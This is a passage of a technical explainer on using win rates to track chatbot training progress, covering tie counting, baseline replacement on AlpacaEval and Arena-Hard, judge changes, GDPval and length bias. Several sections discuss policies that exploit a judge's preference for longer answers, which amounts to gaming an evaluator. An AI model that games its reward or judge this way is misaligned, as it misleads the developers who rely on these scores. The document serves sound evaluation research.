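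The way ties are counted can change the direction of a trend. Suppose an earlier version of Llama 2-Chat had won 40% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 20% and lost 40%. The actual result would then be four points lower in outright wins, but counting ties as half wins, the score would rise from 50% to 51.75%. Many losses would have become ties, which a count of outright wins doesn't reflect. It is safest to report wins, ties and losses separately, as Meta did for its human evaluation.

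### The decline in rhyming

V3 was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions, even though the overall measure was rising. Meta noticed this by reading the model's answers. It probably happened because, up to V3, Meta trained each version only on answers sampled from the version just before it. If V2 seldom wrote good rhymes, V3 would have had few to learn from, even if V1 had written them well.

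From the next round on, Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions, including V1 and V2. The paper reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

An overall win rate is a poor way to find this kind of regression. Suppose 12 of the 584 helpfulness prompts had asked for poems, and V3 lost six of these that V2 had won. The overall win rate would have fallen by one percentage point, and a small improvement on other prompts would have hidden the drop. Win rates for each category would help, but 12 prompts are too few for a reliable win rate, and a developer would first have to think of making rhyming poems a category.

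### Meta's other checks

Meta checked whether its reward models were diverging from human judgement. Three annotators rated the quality of answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores matched their ratings well overall. Meta also trained a more general reward model on public preference data and compared its results with those of the main reward models. Meta found no divergence and suggested that retraining the reward models in each round may have helped.

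The general reward model was a weaker check than it might appear, because Meta had also trained its main reward models partly on public preference data. If that data consistently favoured some superficial feature, both kinds of reward model could have overrated it and still agreed with each other.

Another check compared each new version of Llama 2-Chat with the previous one rather than with ChatGPT. When Meta collected preferences for the next round, it sampled answers from both versions, so the annotators' choices compared the two directly, at no extra cost and on prompts new to both. The paper describes this comparison as a final safeguard against regressions but does not publish the results.

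Meta also measured safety directly, by having testers try to provoke harmful answers and counting how many successful prompts each tester wrote per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing. Meta also reran the successful prompts from earlier tests on each new candidate model, and on average 90% of them no longer drew harmful answers. Those old prompts could have stopped working simply because Meta trained on data from the tests. The hourly count is more informative because testers kept looking for new weaknesses, although it depends on their skill and persistence.

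### Fewer defeats by ChatGPT

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, also used ChatGPT as an outside reference, but reported how often their models lost to it. They took one English and one Chinese supervised model and trained each with a modified PPO. On harmlessness prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, the English model lost to ChatGPT 45% of the time before RLHF and 24% after, while the Chinese model's rate fell from 37% to 29%. These figures cover only the step from supervised training to RLHF, not later rounds.

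A model that loses less often can be winning more, tying more or both. If ties count as half a win, the English model's 21-point drop in losses would raise its score by 10.5 points if all those losses became ties, and by 21 points if they all became wins. The difference matters on harmlessness prompts, where two polite refusals can be equally good.

Comparing the models on harmlessness also affects how much progress we see. When human raters compared the English RLHF model with its supervised model, they preferred the RLHF model on 62% of harmlessness prompts and the supervised model on 5%. On helpfulness prompts, they preferred the RLHF model on 44% and the supervised model on 30%. Losses to ChatGPT may therefore not have fallen as sharply on ordinary requests.

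We also can't directly compare these results with Meta's, even though both teams called their reference model ChatGPT. Zheng and colleagues used different prompts and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, a later version than the one in Meta's human evaluation.

They were more sceptical than Meta about reward scores. In their experiments, settings that led to higher rewards did not necessarily produce answers that people preferred, and they concluded that the score was not a reliable guide to performance during training. Meta retrained its reward models on new answers in every round, which may explain why it saw no such divergence. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two projects differed in many other ways, including model size and the amount of preference data.

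### Meta's choice of opponents for Llama 3

Meta changed both the comparison models and the prompts for Llama 3. When it announced the first of these models in April 2024, it reported human evaluations comparing them with Claude Sonnet, Mistral Medium and GPT-3.5 (Meta, 2024). The 1,800 prompts covered 12 kinds of use, this time including coding and reasoning. Meta kept the prompts from its own modelling teams to prevent them from tuning the models to the test.

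*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) describes six rounds of training that follow the pattern of Llama 2. By then Meta had a much larger model, and its human raters compared it with stronger opponents: GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These opponents are useful for showing customers how Meta's latest model ranks against competitors, but they don't provide a continuous measure of progress from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Meta compared its models with GPT-3.5 in both 2023 and April 2024, but on different prompts. To connect the two sets of results, Meta would have had to run Llama 2-Chat on the new prompts against the same version of GPT-3.5.

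## Scores near 100 percent and the replacement of baselines

A fixed reference gets easier to beat as models improve, until nearly every new version wins nearly every comparison. The maintainers of a public benchmark then usually replace the reference, which they call the baseline, with a stronger one. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which developers often use to track their own training, have both had their baselines replaced this way.

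### AlpacaEval's switch to GPT-4 Turbo

AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare a chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with a baseline's stored answers. In 2023 the baseline was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and the judge was GPT-4. GPT-4 was also at the top of the leaderboard with a win rate of 95.3%, followed by Anthropic's Claude with 88.4% and ChatGPT with 86.1% (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *AlpacaEval*, 2023). GPT-4 had lost only about 38 of the 805 comparisons, so a better model could win at most about 38 more.

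On 3 January 2024 the maintainers released AlpacaEval 2.0, which used GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline "to make the benchmark more challenging" and to have the score reflect the state of the art. A chatbot as good as GPT-4 Turbo now scored 50%, which left plenty of room for better models to score higher.

The judge changed on the same day. GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-4 at about half the price, and the maintainers began to use its probability of preferring each answer instead of a plain choice, so a narrow preference might count as 0.6 of a win. A chatbot's score could therefore differ between the two versions because of the baseline, the judge or the way of counting. (In March 2024 the maintainers also made length-controlled win rates the default.)

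The reference answers can change even when the reference model keeps its name. AlpacaEval grew out of AlpacaFarm, and both compared models with text-davinci-003. AlpacaFarm limited answers to 300 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). AlpacaEval raised the limit to 2,000 and regenerated the baseline's answers. *AlpacaEval* warns that these changes make its results not comparable with AlpacaFarm's.

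### How resolution disappears

Near 100%, the standard error of a win rate shrinks, but more slowly than the gain from a fixed improvement in strength. In Elo points, the standard error therefore grows:

SE in Elo points = 174 / √(n · w(1 − w))

Here n is the number of prompts and w is the win rate. The formula multiplies the ordinary standard error by the steepness of the Elo conversion at w. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts it gives these results:

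| Win rate | After a gain of 100 Elo points | Extra wins in 805 prompts | Standard error in Elo points | Prompts needed to match the precision at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 113 | 12 | 805 |
| 95% | 97.1% | 17 | 28 | about 4,200 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 3 or 4 | 62 | about 20,300 |

If a developer compares two versions without pairing their results by prompt, the 100-point gain is 5.7 standard errors when the win rate starts at 50%, 2.2 at 95%, and only 1.0 at 99%. The developer would easily detect the gain at 50% but could not distinguish it from sampling noise at 99%.

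Published error bars can make a win rate near 100 percent look like a more precise measure of relative strength than it is. On the old AlpacaEval leaderboard, GPT-4's win rate had a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, while a weaker model that scored 41.2% had a standard error of 1.7 points. Converted to Elo points, the standard errors are 27 for GPT-4 and 12 for the weaker model.

The practical ceiling may also be below 100%, because judges are inconsistent. When Li, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the same pairs several times, a single verdict differed from the most common verdict among the others 14.6% of the time. The responses in those pairs were probably closer in quality than in most comparisons of GPT-4 with text-davinci-003, so the figure doesn't apply directly. But if even a tenth of comparisons were decided at random, the ceiling would be 95%, and GPT-4's win rate would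 already have reached it.

### A score of 94% without a new ability

A model can have a very high win rate against a reference without being able to do anything the reference can't. Suppose a developer uses best-of-n sampling, drawing n answers from the reference itself and keeping the one the judge scores highest. The judge then compares that answer with one fresh answer from the same reference.

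The counting argument behind the 80% in the example about Meta's reward models works for any n. Without ties, the fresh answer has the highest of the n + 1 scores with probability 1/(n + 1), and in every other case the chosen answer wins:

P(best of n beats a fresh answer) = n / (n + 1)

Suppose a judge scores answers consistently and its scores are used to pick the best of n answers from a model. The chosen answer beats another single answer from the same model with probability n/(n + 1), which is 94% for n = 16 and 99% for n = 99. The odds of winning are n to 1, so the lead in Elo points is 400 · log₁₀(n), and each doubling of n adds about 120 points. GPT-4's 95.3% win rate against text-davinci-003 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. Choosing the best of 20 answers from text-davinci-003 in this way would have given nearly the same score.

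The result doesn't depend on how good the answers are. If the prompt asks for a proof and all 17 answers are wrong, the best of the first 16 still beats the last one 94% of the time, perhaps because its layout is neater. After enough rejection sampling, a policy may reliably write on the first attempt what the reference wrote once in 17. This helps users, who usually see one answer, but the improvement is in reliability.

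As in Meta's case, the figure would be lower with an independent judge. If half the variance in the scores is noise, a perfect judge would prefer the highest-scoring of 16 responses only about 83% of the time.

A developer can test for this by using best-of-n sampling to strengthen the old reference. By the same counting argument, the best of m answers beats the best of n with probability m/(m + n), so two best-of-16 selections each win half the time. If a policy beats the plain reference 94% of the time but the best of 16 only half the time, it has done no better, by this judge's scores, than picking the best of 16 reference answers. Best-of-16 selection would not explain a policy that still wins 80% against the best of 16. The method also gives the developer a stronger opponent without a new model, but every prompt needs 16 reference answers and 16 scores.

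### Arena-Hard and its newer baseline

Arena-Hard started with a stronger baseline than AlpacaEval's first one. Li, Chiang and colleagues released version 0.1 in April 2024 with GPT-4-0314 as the baseline (*From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). They selected 500 prompts from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, preferring specific, technical requests. GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders, which gave 1,000 judgements per model. A newer GPT-4 Turbo model led the first leaderboard with 82.6%.

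The maintainers wanted a benchmark that could tell models apart, which they measured as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. This share was 87.4% for Arena-Hard and 22.6% for MT-Bench, an older test with 80 conversations. Difficult prompts helped, as GPT-4 beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often on prompts that met more of the maintainers' criteria for difficulty. Harder prompts separate similar models better, but for the same reason they push win rates between models of very different strength towards 0% or 100% sooner.

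A developer who starts from a weak model can have as much trouble seeing early progress against GPT-4 as a developer of a leading model has when win rates approach 100%. On the leaderboard, Google's small Gemma 2B scored 3.0%, with a confidence interval 1.3 percentage points wide, while Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46.8%, with an interval 4.3 points wide. Converted to Elo points, however, Gemma's interval is wider, at 78 points compared with Sonnet's 30.

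Later models raised the top score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* contains judgements of 72 models against GPT-4-0314, and OpenAI's o1-mini has the highest score, 0.79. This score is an average on the judge's graded scale, which counts a slight win for less than a clear one, so it differs from the published win rate. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, has 0.68 on the graded scale and 82.6% on the April leaderboard. For the two highest-scoring models of April 2024, the lead over the baseline in Elo points is about twice as large when calculated from the published win rate as from the graded score. If the same was true of o1-mini, its published win rate would have been about 93%. This rough extrapolation suggests that GPT-4-0314 was nearly too weak to be a useful baseline.

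Version 2.0 uses o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, as a baseline. The benchmark was renewed partly for headroom, but Li and colleagues had also planned frequent updates from the start because developers may tune their models to a fixed set of prompts or accidentally train on them. According to LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2*, which tracks scores on the new version, the prompts cover creative writing, software and mathematics. The best of the 16 models listed there, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, scored 86.2%, and the average was 66.1%.

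The top scores of 82.6% in the first version's April table and 86.2% in the second can't be meaningfully compared, because the later model faced a much stronger opponent on different prompts. Putting them on one chart would make progress look slow. The 3.6-point difference isn't a lower limit on the improvement either, because some of the new prompts may suit the newer model, and LLM Stats' scores may not all come from one judge with one set of instructions.

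### Connecting scores from two references

A developer who replaces the reference between rounds breaks the series in the same way. Suppose the fifth version beat the old reference 94% of the time and the sixth beats a new, stronger one 57% of the time. The drop of 37 points does not show whether the sixth version is better or worse than the fifth. To join the two parts of the series, the developer must score some versions against both references.

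| Version | Against the old reference | Against the new reference | Gap between the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 3 | 85% (301 Elo points) | | |
| Round 4 | 91% (402) | 37% (−92) | 494 |
| Round 5 | 94% (478) | 46% (−28) | 506 |
| Round 6 | | 57% (49) | |

The fourth version is 402 points above the old reference and 92 below the new one, so the references are 494 points apart. The same calculation for the fifth version gives 506, and the average is 500. The sixth version is 49 points above the new reference, so by this estimate it is 549 above the old one and should beat it 96% of the time.

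This calculation assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which each reference has a single strength, so the gap between two references is the same whichever version is used to measure it. The two estimates in the example agree well, but versions from neighbouring rounds probably have similar strengths and weaknesses, so their estimates would tend to agree even if the assumption failed elsewhere. Comparing the references directly is a stricter test. If the gap is 500 points, the old reference should win about 5% of the time. If it wins 15%, the gap is only about 300 points by that measure, and a single joined series would be misleading. InstructGPT's win rates against the supervised model overstated its lead over two distant competitors by about 100 points, so such failures are realistic.

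Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 805 prompts, the estimated gap of 500 points has a standard error of about 19, or somewhat more if the two versions tend to win on the same prompts. Most of this error comes from the old reference, where the win rates are above 90%, so it is better to change references before scores get that high. The error affects any comparison between the sixth version and the third, but not between the sixth and the fifth, which were both scored against the new reference. Those two are 77 points apart, which would have been a gain of only two percentage points against the old reference.

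Bridging takes little work if the developer has stored the old answers. The new reference model answers the old prompts once, and the judge compares its answers with the stored ones from the fourth and fifth versions, so those versions don't have to run again. If the prompts change along with the reference, as they did in Arena-Hard, the old versions have to answer the new prompts, so the developer needs to have kept the models too.

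The regression that AlpacaEval uses to control for length can also predict how often a model would beat a different baseline. Its form guarantees that every model scores 50% against itself, and that if A beats B 70% of the time, B beats A 30% of the time. These are sensible requirements, but predictions can meet them and still be wrong about an untested pair. A leaderboard that compares every model with the same baseline contains no direct evidence about how those models would do against a different one.

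### When the judge has to change

A language model used as a judge can also become unavailable. Replacing it makes earlier and later win rates incomparable, for much the same reason as replacing the reference does, but the problem is harder to correct. Under Bradley-Terry, a new reference shifts every version by the same number of Elo points, whereas a new judge may raise some versions' scores and lower others'.

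Li, Chiang and colleagues measured this by having Claude 3 Opus judge Arena-Hard answers that GPT-4 Turbo had already judged, with GPT-4-0314 as the baseline both times.

| Model | Win rate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 Opus as judge | Change in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125-preview | 78.0% | 76.3% | −17 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4% | 71.8% | +89 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8% | 63.6% | +119 |
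| GPT-4-0613 | 37.9% | 30.6% | −57 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 23.1% | 46.6% | +185 |

No single correction could convert one judge's scores into the other's. Yi, an open model, scored well below GPT-4-0613 when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and well above it when Claude 3 Opus was. The Claude models also gained under Opus, so favouritism may have contributed, but it can't explain Yi's rise. The maintainers found that Opus was more lenient with small errors in code and mathematics and seldom called one answer much better than another. Scores varied much less when the judge stayed the same. Three runs of GPT-4 Turbo on the same GPT-3.5 answers gave win rates between 22.75% and 23.05%.

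*AlpacaEval* is more reassuring because three judges from different companies ranked a small group of models in the same order. But judges can agree on the order and still give different win rates, and a developer who tracks rounds needs to know whether a three-point gain came from training or from the judge.

If the new judge evaluates every version's stored answers, the developer gets a complete new series and can drop the old one. Running both judges for a round or two before the old judge becomes unavailable also shows which kinds of answer they treat differently. If nobody stored the answers and the old versions no longer exist, the series ends.

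AlpacaEval 2.0 now faces this problem. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reports that the official leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024. In August 2025 the software added an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge, but scores from that judge don't belong on the published leaderboard. GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answers are stored, so only its role as judge depends on OpenAI keeping the model available.

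### GDPval, where the reference is expert work

A human reference doesn't go out of date in quite the same way. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced the reference work. Other professionals from the same occupations compare a model's work with the expert's, without knowing which is which, and rate the model's work as better, as good or worse (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025).

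The early scores left plenty of room. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range* gives GPT-4o a score of 13.7% and GPT-5, released about 15 months later, nearly three times as much. On the 220 tasks of the public subset, the best model in OpenAI's first test was Claude Opus 4.1, with just under half. By December, Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, was discussing a score of 70.9%. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported the following:

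| Model | Wins or ties against experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Arora calls the 70.9% a win rate, but OpenAI's headline figure counts every tie as a full success. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons. Depending on how many of the rest were ties, its win rate under the half-win rule could be from 42% to 85%. The public leaderboard also reports wins alone, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the wins-only figure for its default chart.

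The top scores are already hard to tell apart. If OpenAI used the same 220 tasks in April as in its first test, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is then about half a standard error of the difference, and GPT-5.5 Pro may have scored below the ordinary GPT-5.5 by chance. A perfect score also wouldn't mean that a model works better than the best professionals. If six equally skilled experts did each task and a grader kept the best result, that result would beat the work of a seventh, equally skilled expert 86% of the time.

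OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a table of professional tasks with no row for GDPval. Instead of leaving it out, OpenAI could have commissioned better reference work or harder tasks, and either would have needed a way to compare the new scores with the earlier ones.

GDPval-AA, a version by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, keeps the 220 public tasks but compares AI systems' work with each other. It uses language models as judges and converts the results to Elo ratings, which have no fixed ceiling. The ratings still need an anchor, a fixed point that the others are measured from. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes a version anchored to human professional work, while Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a fixed rating of 1600.

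Joining lists from different scales is misleading for these ratings too. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1890 points. On the version 2.1 scale, the newer Claude Opus 5 has 1730 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, has 1866. Combining the two lists would make Opus 5 look 160 points worse than its predecessor. For AA-Briefcase, another of the company's tests, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that the reference values may change as models progress, to keep the scores far enough apart.

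Comparing models with each other can reveal differences that are hard to see in their scores against human experts. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, on GDPval-AA v2. Astra also took fewer steps per task, 24 compared with 45. For a model that beats human experts 85% of the time, a loss of 45 points would lower the win rate to about 81%. With 220 tasks and no pairing of the two models' results by task, this drop is roughly one standard error of the difference, so a developer looking only at the scores against experts could easily have missed it.

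## Longer answers and rising scores in Self-Rewarding Language Models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 to track a model that learned from its own judgements. The win rate doubled between the first version and the third, but the answers also became more than twice as long. Language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the win rate alone doesn't show how much the answers improved.

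### A model that judges its own answers

Yuan and colleagues started from the base Llama 2 70B model, which had no chatbot training. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written example answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer, each with an explanation and a score out of five. This produced the first version, so only the second and third versions were trained on preferences.

In each of the two later rounds, the latest version of the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair. The team then trained the next version by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. The second version trained on 3,964 pairs generated by the first, and the third on 6,942 pairs generated by the second.

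A preference for length could enter this process at several points. The model might give its own longer answers higher scores. Claude 2 might have favored longer answers when it compared checkpoints to help the team decide when to stop training, and GPT-4 might have done the same when it judged the finished versions.

### Scores and lengths by version

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" reports win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and head-to-head comparisons on another 256. In the head-to-head comparisons, GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. The supervised model in the table was trained on the example answers but not on the judging examples.

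| Version | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Wins, ties and losses against the supervised model | Wins, ties and losses against the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.94% | 1,092 | 30.5%, 38.6%, 30.9% | |
| Second | 15.38% | 1,552 | 49.2%, 36.3%, 14.5% | 55.5%, 32.8%, 11.7% |
| Third | 20.44% | 2,552 | 62.5%, 27.7%, 9.8% | 47.7%, 39.8%, 12.5% |

All three comparisons show improvement in both rounds. But GPT-4 judged all of them, and each new version wrote longer answers on average, so the comparisons can't settle whether length explains the improvement.

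The longer answers may have been more complete, or GPT-4 may have scored them higher for being long. The gains fit either explanation. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the second version gained 87 Elo points with answers 42% longer than the first version's. The third gained only 60 more, although its answers were another 64% longer. The smaller gain could mean that length wasn't the main cause, or that extra length raises scores less once answers are long.

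Yuan and colleagues also did their own comparison of the versions with the supervised model on 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. Later versions had a larger lead, as in the GPT-4 evaluation. But people often prefer longer answers too, so this doesn't rule out an effect of length.

Tests with fixed correct answers show no increase in knowledge. From the first version of the model to the third, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a factual test. It stayed at about 69% on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects. "Self-Rewarding Language Models" notes that the training prompts had little to do with such tests, so the small declines don't show that the chat answers got worse. They do suggest that any improvement was in how the model used what it already knew.

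### A reward for length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, had already tested how much length alone could raise win rates. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference data. They then repeated the training with a reward that ignored content and was highest when an answer reached a target length. A third method picked the longest of eight answers from the supervised model, with no further training. The table gives each method's win rate against the supervised model.

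| Preference data | Learned reward model | Reward for length alone | Longest of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: questions with human preferences | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange: technical questions with user votes | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD: conversations with artificial preferences | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The reward for length reproduced three quarters of the gain in win rate above 50% on WebGPT, and all of it on the other two datasets. OpenAI models simulated the human judges on 500 prompts per dataset, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may favour length themselves.

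But length alone did not determine the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for diverging from the supervised model discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learned to write more descriptive answers. Without this penalty, the win rate on WebGPT fell to 53% even though the answers were longer.

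The team also compared answers of similar length and found that 2% of the increase in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. These experiments covered a single round with small models, so they don't measure how much of the gain in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* came from length. They do show that a policy can reach a win rate near 60% against its supervised model without a reward model that recognises quality.

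### Progress at a nearly constant length

A later experiment found that self-judging can raise the win rate without longer answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reran the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and changed how it selected preference pairs. The preferred answer was the shortest of those scoring near the top, and the rejected answer was the longest of those scoring near the bottom. For example, if scores ranged from 1 to 5 and "near the top" meant the top tenth of that range, the preferred answer would be the shortest one scoring at least 4.6.

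Over four rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 25.1% to 35.4%, while the average answer length barely changed, from 1,943 to 2,005. The paper's own method, which also trains the model to judge better, reached 39.5% at the same length.

Self-judging can therefore produce real gains, at least by this judge's standards. We can't infer from this how much of the original increase was real, because the rerun began with a different model that was already a capable chatbot.

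### The length-controlled win rate

Most developers can't repeat their training to find out what length contributed, but they can adjust the win rate afterwards. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the reference's. They fit this formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = logistic(a + b · tanh(d/s) + c · g)

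The logistic function, the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, takes the sum of three terms:

- The model term, a, is the difference in strength between the model and the reference.
- The length term depends on d, the difference in length between the two answers, divided by s, the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each extra sentence matters less as the difference grows. The coefficient b measures how strongly length affects the verdict.
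- The prompt term combines g, the difficulty of the prompt for the reference, with c, which measures how much that difficulty affects this model's chance of winning.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of every prompt from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then keep those values fixed and estimate a, b and c for each model separately. Finally, they set d to zero, calculate the probability of a win on every prompt, and average the results.

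Suppose a = −0.5 and b = 1, the prompt term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference's. The formula gives the model a 57% chance of winning. Setting the length difference to zero lowers the chance to 38%, and that 38% is what this prompt contributes to the length-controlled win rate.

Each model has its own regression, so adding a new version doesn't change the scores of earlier ones, which is convenient for tracking rounds. The correction therefore varies by version and isn't a fixed penalty per character. If a version's longer answers win no more often than its shorter ones, b is close to zero and the correction changes little. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) attributes one model's low score to a penalty for answers about 200 characters longer than another model's, but the difference in length doesn't determine the correction by itself.

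The correction reordered the leaderboard. GPT-4-0613, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open model based on Mistral, with answers averaging 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

Correcting for length affects a claim in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which reported that its third version had overtaken GPT-4-0613. GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers averaged 2,049 characters. The paper doesn't state its unit of length, but if it also counted characters, the third version's answers were longer than the reference answers. In that case, the correction, which nearly doubled GPT-4-0613's score, would probably have lowered the third version's win rate of 20.4%.

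### How well the correction works

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be as concise as possible or to answer "with as much detail as possible". Ideally, this instruction would make little difference to a model's score. Converting their win rates to Elo points shows how much of the difference remained:

| Model | Raw win rate, concise and detailed | Difference in Elo points | Length-controlled win rate, concise and detailed | Difference in Elo points |
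|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% and 24.6% | 125 | 23.0% and 23.2% | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% and 64.3% | 313 | 41.9% and 51.6% | 68 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% and 24.4% | 201 | 18.2% and 30.3% | 116 |

The correction removed almost all of the difference for Mixtral but less than half for Claude 2.1. Claude's concise answers may have left out something useful, or the correction may have been too small. For the six models tested, the standard deviation of scores across the instructions fell from about 25% to 10% of the average score.

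Length control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters favour length too, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that it is a dominant style factor in such votes. The better match may therefore mean that GPT-4 Turbo favours length more strongly than people do. But a correlation across 38 models of very different strength is weak evidence that the corrected win rate can rank two successive versions of one chatbot.

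*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction also needs each model to write some long and some short answers, because otherwise the regression can't estimate how length affects that model's chance of winning. AlpacaEval doesn't check whether models do this. If nearly every answer from a late version is much longer than the reference's, the length-controlled win rate describes answers that the version hardly ever writes. The paper suggests asking such a model for shorter or longer answers to supply the missing lengths.

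Even with enough variation, an apparent effect of length can reflect something else, such as answer quality. When Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's weaker answers down to a few characters, an early form of the regression attributed the losses to length and raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then limited how much the length term could explain, which reduced the score to 12.2%. A policy could cause a milder version of this problem by accident if it wrote short answers mainly to prompts it handled badly.

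Useful detail also makes answers longer. If a new version of a model adds a missing step to a recipe, its answer gets longer and better, and the regression may attribute part of the improvement to length. Training methods that reduce length bias have the same problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the training data by length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

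### Raw win rates and matched references

The raw win rate is observed directly from the answers users would receive, whereas the length-controlled win rate is an estimate. The raw win rate can also be closer to human judgement. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo three different instructions and had both people and a language model compare its answers with AlpacaEval's usual reference.

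They also tested an alternative called AdapAlpaca, which changes the reference instead of adjusting the score. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers to each prompt, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge then compared each tested answer with the reference answer in the same length range.

| Instruction | Humans, usual reference | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Humans, matched reference | AdapAlpaca |
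|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With the usual reference, the raw win rates were within about five points of the human ones, while the length-controlled win rates were off by as much as 24. Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable. This comparison is partly unfair, because length control isn't meant to predict what people think of answers of unequal length. The human results with matched references are a better test. Against those, the length-controlled win rates were off by 6, 2 and 10 points, so length control still overcorrected for the concise answers and for those in the last row.

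AdapAlpaca came within about one point of the human results in every case. People's preferences also depended on the reference's length. With length-matched references, the human win rate for the last instruction dropped from 66.7% to 58.9%, which halves the lead in Elo points. Either people also reward length, or the longer reference answers were better.

Hu and colleagues then used AdapAlpaca to measure how much DPO had improved Tülu 2, a family of open chatbots. For the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the ordinary win rate from 7.3% to 15.7% and the matched one from 10.9% to 17.9%. In Elo points, matching reduced the gain by a third for this model and by nearly half for the two smaller ones.

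Matching is less suited to tracking rounds because the reference is no longer fixed. DPO increased the average length of the largest Tülu model's answers from 184 to 267 words, so many of them moved from the 0–200 range to the 200–400 range and were compared with different reference answers. GPT-4 Turbo may not write equally well at every length, particularly if it has to write 900 words on a simple question. A policy could therefore raise its win rate by moving into a range where the reference answers are weak.

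The main argument against relying on raw win rates is that training can exploit a judge's preferences. AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first because people showed similar biases in the data the developers had studied. According to Dubois and colleagues, later use of the leaderboard showed that model developers could exploit the judge's biases far more than human biases. Reporting the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average length for every round lets readers see when these measures diverge.

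### How length grows over repeated rounds

Repeated training can compound a small preference for longer answers. If each round makes answers 10% longer, they will be 61% longer after five rounds. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, found that training in several rounds improved benchmark scores but lengthened answers more than a single round did.

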